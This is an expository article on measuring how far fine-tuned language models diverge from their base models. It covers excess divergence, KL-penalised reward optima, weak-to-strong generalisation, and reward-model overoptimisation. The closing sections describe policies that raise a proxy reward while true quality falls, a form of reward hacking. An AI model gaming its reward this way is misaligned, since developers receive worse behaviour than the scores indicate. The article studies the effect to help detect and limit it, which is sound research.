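$$\underbrace{a\log\frac{a}{z}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-z}}_{\text{needed to move the success rate}}+\underbrace{a\,\mathrm{KL}(q^+\|p^+)}_{\text{change within right answers}}+\underbrace{(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q^-\|p^-)}_{\text{change within wrong answers}}$$

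The minimum divergence needed to reach a success rate of *a* depends only on *a* and the base model's success rate. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this minimum the divergence cost and shows that any policy with a success rate above *a* must diverge by more. Any excess divergence comes from changes in relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones. It is zero only if the fine-tuned model keeps the base model's relative probabilities within each group.

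Going from 40% to 70% needs

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.392-0.208=0.184\text{ nats per response.}$$

If a team measures 12 nats of divergence on this task, about 11.8 of them were not needed for the gain. A fall in accuracy from 40% to 10% would need 0.23 nats, which also leaves about 11.8. The total is therefore almost no evidence of whether accuracy rose or fell. The sampling error in the estimate could easily be larger than the divergence needed for either change.

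The cost of a gain depends on where it starts as well as on its size.

| Change in success rate | Minimum from Pinsker's inequality (nats) | Exact minimum reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 40% to 70% | 0.18 | 0.184 |
| 1% to 31% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 40% to 100% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1% to 100% | 1.96 | 4.61 |

Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for success rates near the middle of the range, but far too loose for a base model that rarely succeeds. Dymetman also notes that the divergence needed for an improvement is at most −log *z*, the amount needed to always be right, where *z* is the base model's success rate. All 12 nats could be necessary only if the base model got the right answer less often than about once in 160,000 attempts.

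*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also derives a version of the split for forward KL. Going from 40% to 70% needs at least 0.192 nats of forward KL, so the two directions are close here. But the minimum forward KL grows without limit as the tuned model's wrong answers disappear, because the base model still gives them. A team therefore needs to compare a measured divergence with the minimum for the same direction.

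### The closest policy with the same success rate

The excess has a second meaning, which makes it easier to interpret. Among all policies with success rate *a*, one is closest to the base model in reverse KL. It multiplies the probability of every right response by *a*/*z* and of every wrong response by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *z*), and changes nothing else. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess divergence of a fine-tuned model equals its divergence from this closest policy:

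$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\|p_{\text{base}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{closest}}\|p_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\|p_{\text{closest}})$$

The proof uses the fact that the closest policy's log-ratio to the base takes one value for all right responses and another for all wrong ones. The average log-ratio therefore depends only on the success rate. Since the fine-tuned model and the closest policy have the same success rate, the average is the same over either one's responses. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base leaves the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the closest policy.

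Wang and colleagues developed the theorem to explain why self-distillation moved their models further from the base model than GRPO did. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra information, such as a solution. The proof does not depend on this training method, so the theorem applies to any fine-tuned model whose base model gives every response a nonzero probability.

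The theorem also expresses the excess as a sum over tokens, which could in principle show where in a response the excess arises. This would take a lot of compute, because the closest policy's probability for each token depends on how likely the base model is to reach a right answer after writing that token. A team would have to estimate this by sampling many continuations. The total is much easier to compute because it requires only the KL and the two success rates.

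Best-of-n stays as close to the base model as any policy with the same success rate can, provided that a checker marks responses right or wrong and the developer breaks ties at random. It chooses the base model's right answers more often, without favouring any right answer over another. Keeping the best of two responses raises a 40% success rate to 64% with a divergence of 0.117 nats, while the general formula allows up to 0.193.

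Trained models can also come close to this minimum. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards the solutions closest to the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different amounts of excess divergence because their developers trained them differently.

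### Hard questions need more divergence

The minimum of 0.184 nats assumes that the base model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which can raise the minimum a lot.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The base model always answers 40 of them correctly and gets each of the other 60 right once in 1,000 attempts. Fine-tuning makes the model reliable on 30 of those 60 and changes nothing else. Accuracy again rises from about 40% to about 70%. But each of those 30 questions requires a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the average over the whole test is 2.1 nats instead of 0.184. If the measured divergence is 12 nats, the excess is 9.9 nats rather than 11.8.

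A calculation from average accuracy gives the minimum divergence that could have been needed, and it overstates the excess whenever accuracy started at different levels or improved by different amounts across questions. Calculating the needed and excess divergence for each question and then averaging the results avoids this problem, but it is hard to do for the questions that matter most. If the base model fails all 100 attempts at a question, its true success rate might be one in 1,000 or one in a million. Making it always right would need 6.9 nats of divergence in the first case and 13.8 in the second.

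Excess divergence may also be unavoidable, because the closest policy is closest among all possible probability distributions, and a given network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three tokens and is right if the last matches the first. The base model is right 35% of the time, so perfect accuracy requires a divergence of at least 1.05 nats. But the model under training sees only the previous token when it writes the next, so it can't copy the first token to the end while leaving the middle one free. It therefore can't reach high accuracy without some excess divergence. As the KL penalty weakens, its accuracy approaches 100% and it puts more than 99% of its probability on a single sequence, all zeros.

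### What the excess can consist of

Style, length and format can account for a very large excess. Suppose the earlier base model, which opens one reply in 1,000 with a greeting, also puts a table in one reply in 100. Suppose too that the greeting and the table are independent of each other and of whether the answer is right. A fine-tuned model that always includes both has an excess of log 100,000, or 11.5 nats, which is nearly all of the 11.8 nats in the example.

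Serious damage can add much less divergence. Suppose the base model admits that it is unsure in half of its wrong answers, while the fine-tuned model is wrong 30% of the time and never admits that it is unsure. That adds 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.2 nats. Users would probably mind this far more than the greeting, although it adds less than a fiftieth as much divergence. The excess also covers only the prompts on which the team measured it, so it leaves out damage to other abilities.

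Part of the excess may be a loss of variety. If the base model is equally likely to give any of 100 right answers to a question and the fine-tuned model always gives the same one, this adds 4.6 nats of divergence among the right answers without improving accuracy. The lost variety matters to someone who samples many attempts in the hope of finding different answers, but not to someone who wants one correct proof.

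The excess can also contain improvements that the test doesn't grade. Suppose the base model gives a right answer 40% of the time, but one that is both right and clearly explained only 4% of the time. The fine-tuned model is right 70% of the time, and always explains its right answers clearly. The gain needs 0.184 nats of divergence if the test grades only correctness, and 1.65 if it grades both. Grading clarity as well moves about 1.5 nats from the excess to the needed part, even though neither model has changed.

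Even on the original test, a change that counts as excess may have helped to produce the gain. For example, a base model might work through the problem in 40% of its replies, and be right in 90% of those but only 10% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 42%. If fine-tuning makes it work through every problem, its accuracy rises to 90% and it diverges from the base model by 0.92 nats. The smallest divergence that could raise accuracy that far is 0.51 nats. The other 0.41 nats come from eliminating replies without working, among both the right answers and the wrong ones. Restoring the old share of these replies to remove the excess would also undo the improvement.

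A large excess can still justify closer testing. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models of several sizes for safety, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics with settings from gentle to aggressive. Helpfulness scores nearly collapsed in every model at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token. Over a 100-token response that is 30 nats, more than any improvement on a task graded right or wrong could require unless the base model succeeded less than once in 10 trillion attempts. So almost all the divergence at that point was excess.

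That threshold is an observation about those models and that training data, and the mathematics of the split doesn't predict it. Wang and colleagues connect excess divergence to forgetting by assuming that, among models equally good at the new task, those with more forward KL lose more of their old abilities. Their theorem establishes how much excess a model has, but finding out whether that excess does harm requires testing the abilities it might have affected.

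## Cases in which the size of the change equals the size of the improvement

Divergence from the base model usually sets only an upper limit on how much a model can have improved. In a few special cases, it equals the improvement or sets a minimum for it. This happens when a model reaches the exact optimum of a reward with a KL penalty, and when a model is the closest one to the base that meets a true constraint. A similar result holds for strong models that learn from weak teachers, but it uses the distance from the teacher rather than from the base model.

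### The optimum of a penalised reward

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus *b* times the reverse KL, where *b* is the strength of the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

If the network could represent any distribution, the best policy would be

$$p_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this by rewriting the objective as $b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{opt}})$. Training can't change the first term, and the second costs nothing only when *p* equals $p_{\text{opt}}$.

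Taking logarithms expresses the reward of every response through the change in its probability:

$$r=b\log\frac{p_{\text{opt}}}{p_{\text{base}}}+b\log Z.$$

Over the optimum's own responses, the log-ratio averages to the reverse KL. Over the base model's responses, it averages to minus the forward KL. Subtracting the base model's average reward from the optimum's cancels log *Z* and leaves

$$\text{gain}=b\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{opt}})\big].$$

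In the earlier task, the base model is right 40% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then with *b* = 0.798 the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/0.798}$, or 3.5. The odds rise from 2:3 to 7:3, which raises the success rate to 70%. The reverse and forward KLs are again 0.184 and 0.192 nats. Their sum is 0.376, and multiplying it by *b* gives 0.30, which equals the gain in accuracy.

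Neither KL can be negative, so any divergence at this optimum means the reward went up. None of the divergence is excess, because the optimum is the closest to the base of all policies with a 70% success rate.

Converting divergence into gain requires the value of *b*, as the same task shows with weaker penalties.

| *b* | Success rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.798 | 70% | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.30 |
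| 0.5 | 83% | 0.394 | 0.469 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.856 | 2.094 | 0.59 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the total divergence grows almost eightfold while the gain only doubles.

The identity also works for rewards with no maximum, including the normally distributed rewards that reach Mroueh's limit.

In principle, a team that knew *b* could calculate the gain without scoring any responses. It would sample from both models, average the log-ratio over each set of samples, and multiply the difference between the two averages by *b*. This works even when the prompts mix easy and hard questions, because the identity holds for each prompt and therefore for the average.

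### Runs that end somewhere else

The calculation fails if training stops early. Suppose the run with *b* = 0.798 gets only as far as 55%, again without any excess. The two KLs then add up to 0.091 nats, so the formula gives a gain of 7 points when the true gain is 15. (The policy at 55% is the optimum for a stronger penalty, *b* = 1.65, and with that value the formula is right again.)

Excess divergence causes a much larger error in the other direction, making the formula overestimate the gain. If the run reaches 70% but has a reverse KL of 12 nats, the formula gives a gain of at least 9.6 on a score that can't exceed 1. This impossible figure at least shows that the model isn't at the optimum.

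An exact formula exists for any policy, but it needs more information. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that a policy's penalised reward falls short of the optimum's by *b* times its KL from the optimum. Applying this to both the fine-tuned model and the base gives

$$\text{gain}=b\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\|p_{\text{base}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\|p_{\text{opt}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\|p_{\text{opt}})\big].$$

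The last term, divergence from the optimum, lets the formula distinguish improvement from decline, which divergence from the base alone cannot do. A model whose accuracy fell from 40% to 12.5% has a reverse KL of 0.185 nats from the base, almost the same as the model that rose to 70%. But it is 0.721 nats from the optimum, and the formula gives a loss of 27.5 percentage points. A team would need to know the optimum to use the formula, and if it could sample from the optimum, it would deploy that instead.

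Part of the result holds even if training doesn't reach the optimum. The base model incurs no penalty, so its penalised reward is just its average reward. If training doesn't lower the penalised reward, the gain in average reward must be at least *b* times the reverse KL. This bound provides a check on a finished run. If a model gained 30 points at 12 nats, training raised its penalised reward if *b* was below 0.025 and lowered it if *b* was higher.

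Real runs probably end far from the optimum. Shah and colleagues' Qwen model scored 64.0% on competition mathematics with a coefficient of 0.05. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal model at that coefficient would have odds of answering correctly $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the base model's. It would almost always solve a training problem that the base model solved once in a million attempts. The comparison is loose, because the optimum is defined on the training problems and the score comes from a test, but the gap is very wide.

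The formula also requires a reverse-KL penalty. GRPO's usual penalty acts more like forward KL, and *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF* gives a different optimum for that case. A response's probability is then proportional to 1/(*c* − *r*) instead of $e^{r/b}$, with *c* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. On the 40% task with *b* = 0.798, this optimum reaches 67.5%, a gain of 27.5 points, while the reverse-KL formula gives a gain of 24.9.

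The reward also has to be correct. If training rewarded wrong answers, accuracy at the optimum would fall from 40% to 16%, and *b* times the sum of the two KLs would equal the drop in accuracy.

### The closest model that meets a true constraint

Sometimes a team knows one fact about good responses without knowing what the best responses look like. Suppose experts would give some distribution of answers to a question, which will be the target. The team doesn't know the target, but it does know the average of some quantity over the experts' answers, such as the share that cite a source. A requirement that a model match this average is a linear constraint. If the fine-tuned model is the closest distribution to the base, in reverse KL, that meets the constraint, then

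$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{target}}\|p_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{target}}\|p_{\text{tuned}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\|p_{\text{base}}).$$

In these cases, KL(target ‖ base) = KL(target ‖ fine-tuned) + KL(fine-tuned ‖ base). This is the Pythagorean identity associated with Imre Csiszár, with KL divergence in place of squared length and the fine-tuned model at the right angle. Fine-tuning therefore brought the model closer to the target by exactly as much as it moved the model away from the base.

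*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this equality with the argument behind Wang and colleagues' theorem on excess divergence, which is a special case. Here the fine-tuned model is the distribution closest to the base that satisfies the constraint, so none of its divergence is excess. Its log-ratio to the base is a constant plus a multiple of the constrained quantity. That quantity has the same average over the target's responses as over the fine-tuned model's, so the log-ratio does too. The log-ratio's average over the target's responses is how much fine-tuning reduced the KL from the target, and its average over the fine-tuned model's responses is that model's KL from the base.

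For example, a base model might give three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while experts give them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The team knows only that experts choose answer 1 a fifth of the time. The model closest to the base that matches this rate has probabilities 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, because it shares the freed probability between answers 2 and 3 in their old ratio. Its KL divergence from the base is 0.193 nats. The experts' KL divergence from the model falls from 0.233 to 0.040 nats, also by 0.193.

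Improvement here means that the model gives the experts' answers about 1.21 times as much probability, on geometric average. Individual probabilities can still get worse, as with answer 3, whose probability was already right at 0.2 and is now too high.

A constraint can be as simple as "experts are always right". If the base model is right 40% of the time, the closest model that is always right has a reverse KL of 0.916 nats from the base model. Switching to that model reduces the KL from the experts by the same amount, whichever right answers they prefer.

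### False constraints and distant solutions

If the constraint is false, the identity no longer holds. Dymetman's general version has an extra term that depends on the gap between the constrained average and the target's average, and this term can be large enough that fine-tuning makes the model worse. The table uses the same base and experts but different beliefs about answer 1.

| Share the team requires for answer 1 | KL of tuned model from base | Fall in KL from the target |
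|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.046 | 0.139 |
| 20% (true) | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 5% | 0.495 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.637 | −0.236 |

The base model gives answer 1 too often, so a required share of 5% or 1% changes it in the right direction, but by too much. Only the model that diverges most from the base ends up farther from the experts than the base was.

In the 35% row, by contrast, the improvement is larger than the divergence. A team that required "at most 35%" would get this same model, and the experts meet that requirement. The requirement describes a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two distributions that meet it also meets it. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) credits Csiszár and colleagues with the general result that when the target lies in a convex set and the fine-tuned model is the set's closest member to the base, the improvement is at least as large as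 the divergence. A team that sets a cautious but true constraint therefore has this guarantee, which it would lose by setting an overconfident one.

The same inequality gives a lower-bound version of the reward identity when a developer can choose only from a convex set of policies that includes the base. The best policy in the set increases reward by at least *b* times the sum of the KL divergences between it and the base in each direction. The policies a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set, because one network usually can't reproduce the average of two networks' output probabilities.

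A fine-tuned model that meets a true constraint can still be worse than the base if it isn't the closest model to the base that meets it. For example, a fine-tune with probabilities 0.2, 0.08 and 0.72 gives answer 1 exactly as often as the experts do, but it diverges from the base by 0.633 nats and is 0.720 nats farther from the target than the base was. *The Boltzmann structure of sampling* (2026) shows that the closest distribution is the only one whose divergence from the base equals its improvement for every target that meets the constraint.

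The training method affects how near a model comes to this condition. Shenfeld and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that policy-gradient training converges to the solution closest to the base model, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning can also reach that solution if its examples come from the right distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number. They worked out the closest perfectly accurate distribution and trained a small network on labels drawn from it. Nobody can write down that distribution for open-ended text.

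### Disagreement with a weak teacher

When correct labels are scarce, a developer can fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The student sometimes ends up more accurate than its teacher, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student's disagreement with the teacher sets a minimum for its advantage. They measure error by the average squared difference from the truth, and call the average squared difference between student and teacher the misfit. Their theorem is

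$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}.$$

Suppose a teacher model grades two copies of one essay, one neatly formatted and one not. The essay deserves a 3, but the teacher gives the copies 5 and 2. The student's internal representation of an essay leaves out formatting, so it has to give both copies the same grade, and 3.5 fits the teacher's grades best. The teacher's mean squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the student's is 0.25. The student's error is therefore lower by 2.25, which is also the misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's grades and the teacher's.

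The proof is again about a right angle. Call the truth *f*, the teacher *w* and the student *s*. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}(f-w)^2=\mathbb{E}(f-s)^2+\mathbb{E}(s-w)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-w)].$$

The student fits the teacher's labels as well as any function available to it. If those functions form a convex set that contains the truth, a small step from the student towards the truth stays in the set. That step can't improve the fit, so the last term can't be negative, and dropping it gives the theorem.

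The theorem doesn't involve the student's base model. If the student would have given both copies a 3 before fine-tuning, training on the teacher's labels made it worse, although it still beats the teacher by 2.25. If it would have given both a 0, training improved it a lot. The misfit is 2.25 either way, so it is not evidence that the student improved on its base model.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, that its available functions form a convex set, and that training finds the best fit. The next table shows what happens when these assumptions are dropped one at a time.

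| What changes | True grades | Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Formatting affects the true grade | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| The student can give only 1 or 4 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Training stops before the best fit | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 6, 6 | 2.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

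In the second row, the student and teacher give the same grades as in the first, but the misfit now equals the student's loss. Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal with small networks. When an 8-layer network learned from a 2-layer one, its gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the roles, the misfit matched the student's loss. The 8-layer network also lost its advantage when they cut the data for learning representations from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The smaller network then had the better representation, so being larger wasn't enough to make a student "strong".

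The relation held less closely on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a chemistry model on labels from each of eight smaller models, then subtracted each student's misfit from its teacher's error to predict which student would be best. This picked the best student on two of three datasets. On the third, the student with the lowest predicted error had a prediction of −0.16, which is impossible for a squared error. Its actual error was 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student.

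*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, where the misfit becomes KL(student || teacher). Training has to minimise this quantity, whereas ordinary training on a teacher's labels minimises KL(teacher || student). The usual classifiers don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted mixture of *k* classifiers, which leaves an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

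Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions of it as students on four text datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students both disagreed more with the teacher and improved more on it. Under the theorem, the improvement should be at least as large as the disagreement, or misfit, but it was consistently smaller. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the gap to the students' inability to fit the true labels, since even students trained on those labels had substantial loss. When they scored both models against the best available student instead of the true labels, improvement and misfit matched more closely. The theorem also applies to loss, so it doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

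*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth. Without them, the guaranteed gain is only the misfit minus a residual, averaged over repeated training runs. The residual is the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by its root-mean-square distance from the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. If the student has learned what those teachers have in common and none of their individual mistakes, the residual is zero and the guaranteed gain equals the misfit. But developers usually can't compute the average teacher, and the student's error is what they are trying to find out.

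## When the reward being optimised is only a proxy

At the exact optimum of a penalised reward, any divergence from the base model means that the reward went up. A higher reward is an improvement only if the reward measures what the developer wants. Usually it is a proxy reward, a score used in place of something harder to measure, such as how useful a reply is. That harder-to-measure quality is called the true reward. Training can keep raising the proxy reward after the true reward has started to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

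### Why true reward can peak and then fall

A common proxy is a reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people will prefer. Suppose its score is the true reward plus random error, and that the error has nothing to do with the response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if both parts are normally distributed, then

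$$\text{rise in true reward}=\text{rise in proxy reward}\times\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward}+\text{variance of error}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

The true reward can fall if the errors follow a different distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that when extreme errors are common enough, continually raising the minimum score for keeping a response brings the average true reward back to the base model's level, even if the errors are independent of quality. The true reward can also fall if the errors depend on the response. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model might learn that longer is always better, and the policy would then write answers so long that the extra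 length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the falls they measured came from failures like this, where responses are outside the range of the reward model's training data.

Errors that average out to zero can also have this effect, as an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose the true quality of a base model's responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's scores are exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but its scores for the rest have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A developer keeps only responses whose proxy score is above a cut-off.

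| Cut-off | Responses kept | KL from base (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.99 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.96 | 0.34 |

Raising the cut-off from 1 to 3 triples the divergence and removes more than half of the gain. Truly excellent responses are rare, so most responses with very high scores are ordinary ones whose scores are inflated by error. At much higher cut-offs the average slowly recovers, but it never reaches 1.

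### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured these curves in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

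The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas described it well, where *d* is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| *d* at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
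| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so log *d* = α/β − 1 at the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, log *d* is 1.5, *d* is 4.48, and the KL is about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
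| Gold reward (standard deviations) | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 0.79 | −0.84 |

The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so at 200 nats it would be about three times as high as at 20, even though the model would by then be worse than its base.

In this example, the gold reward is 1.0 at 1 nat and again at about 87 nats. The reward rises with divergence up to the peak and then falls, so a team can't tell which side of the peak a model is on from its divergence alone. It can make a good guess if it has fitted the curve on earlier runs, because the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues also chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to about 10.

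A curve fitted to one training method doesn't apply to another, though the general shape is similar. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

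The peak also depends on the reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move farther from the base model before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Collecting fresh preferences as the policy changes should also move the peak to a higher divergence. Gao and colleagues calculate that *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. In the invented example, 100 nats against one reward model gives a gain of 0.79, while the same total distance in four rounds would give about 6.3. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. By this calculation,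 though, a team can learn little from total divergence unless it also knows how the reward was kept up to date.

The gold model was only a stand-in for human judges. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. These experiments measure the gap between two models' judgements, and people could disagree with both.

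### How much preference data the proxy had

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers train a reward model on *M* comparisons and let the policy diverge by at most *K* nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

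They derive this from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction *p* of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from *K* is the square-root bound for sub-Gaussian rewards. The limit from *M* comes from the number of responses compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of *N* independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean, so even a perfect choice among the roughly *N* = 2*pM* relevant responses can't exceed this bound on average.

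Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen dataset can come within a constant factor of the limit. The developer picks about √(2*M*) responses and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking of them. The result has the same form when labels are noisy, with a constant that depends on the noise.

Suppose every response is relevant to every prompt, so *p* is 1. With 600 comparisons, the data limit applies beyond 7.1 nats of divergence, and the largest possible gain is 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit applies beyond 13.3 nats, and the largest possible gain is 5.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data therefore supports only about 6 more nats of useful divergence. Any divergence beyond the limit is excess, even if the proxy score keeps rising. In practice *p* is unknown and probably much smaller, which lowers the limit.

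The model explains a plateau better than a fall. If the proxy is the best estimate that the data allow, choosing responses with higher proxy scores never lowers the expected true reward. A falling curve therefore means that the reward model is not the best estimate its data allow.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, kept the best of *n* by proxy score, and recorded the highest gold score at any *n*. They also tried giving high-scoring responses more weight, which approximates the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty.

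The square root of log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) in the peak gold score across the three proxy sizes and both methods. It explained about 95% to 96% when realistic noise changed about a third of the labels.

The fit is stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, the square root of log *M* had an R² of 0.992 and plain log *M* had 0.990. With noisy labels, plain log *M* fitted slightly better. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.571 and 0.803 for exact labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square root of log *M* fitted better than plain log *M*.

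The larger datasets also covered more prompts, from 2 at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest, so part of the effect may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy. It remains an open question whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning, which uses KL much less efficiently.

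### Reward models that write their verdicts

Newer reward models are often language models that read two responses and write which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied these judges in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for short stories, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before answering. In the main experiments, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and training made that story more likely relative to the other.

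The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the gold judge at each run's best point. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain this result. In another comparison, a version of one judge from partway through its training was 79.2% accurate and produced a better policy than the final version, which was 82.3% accurate.

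One run with a reasoning judge shows overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating under its training judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating under the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. These changes imply that the later model's stories would beat the earlier model's about 72% of the time under the training judge, but about 15% of the time under the gold judge.

In another set of runs, with a judge that answered immediately, more divergence went with better stories. The weakest pull towards the base model gave the highest gold rating, 1122 at a recorded KL of 0.89, while the strongest pull gave 357 at a KL of 0.06. These runs may have stopped before reaching their peak. The KL values had also been smoothed before they were saved, and Raychev and colleagues decline to draw a safe limit from them.

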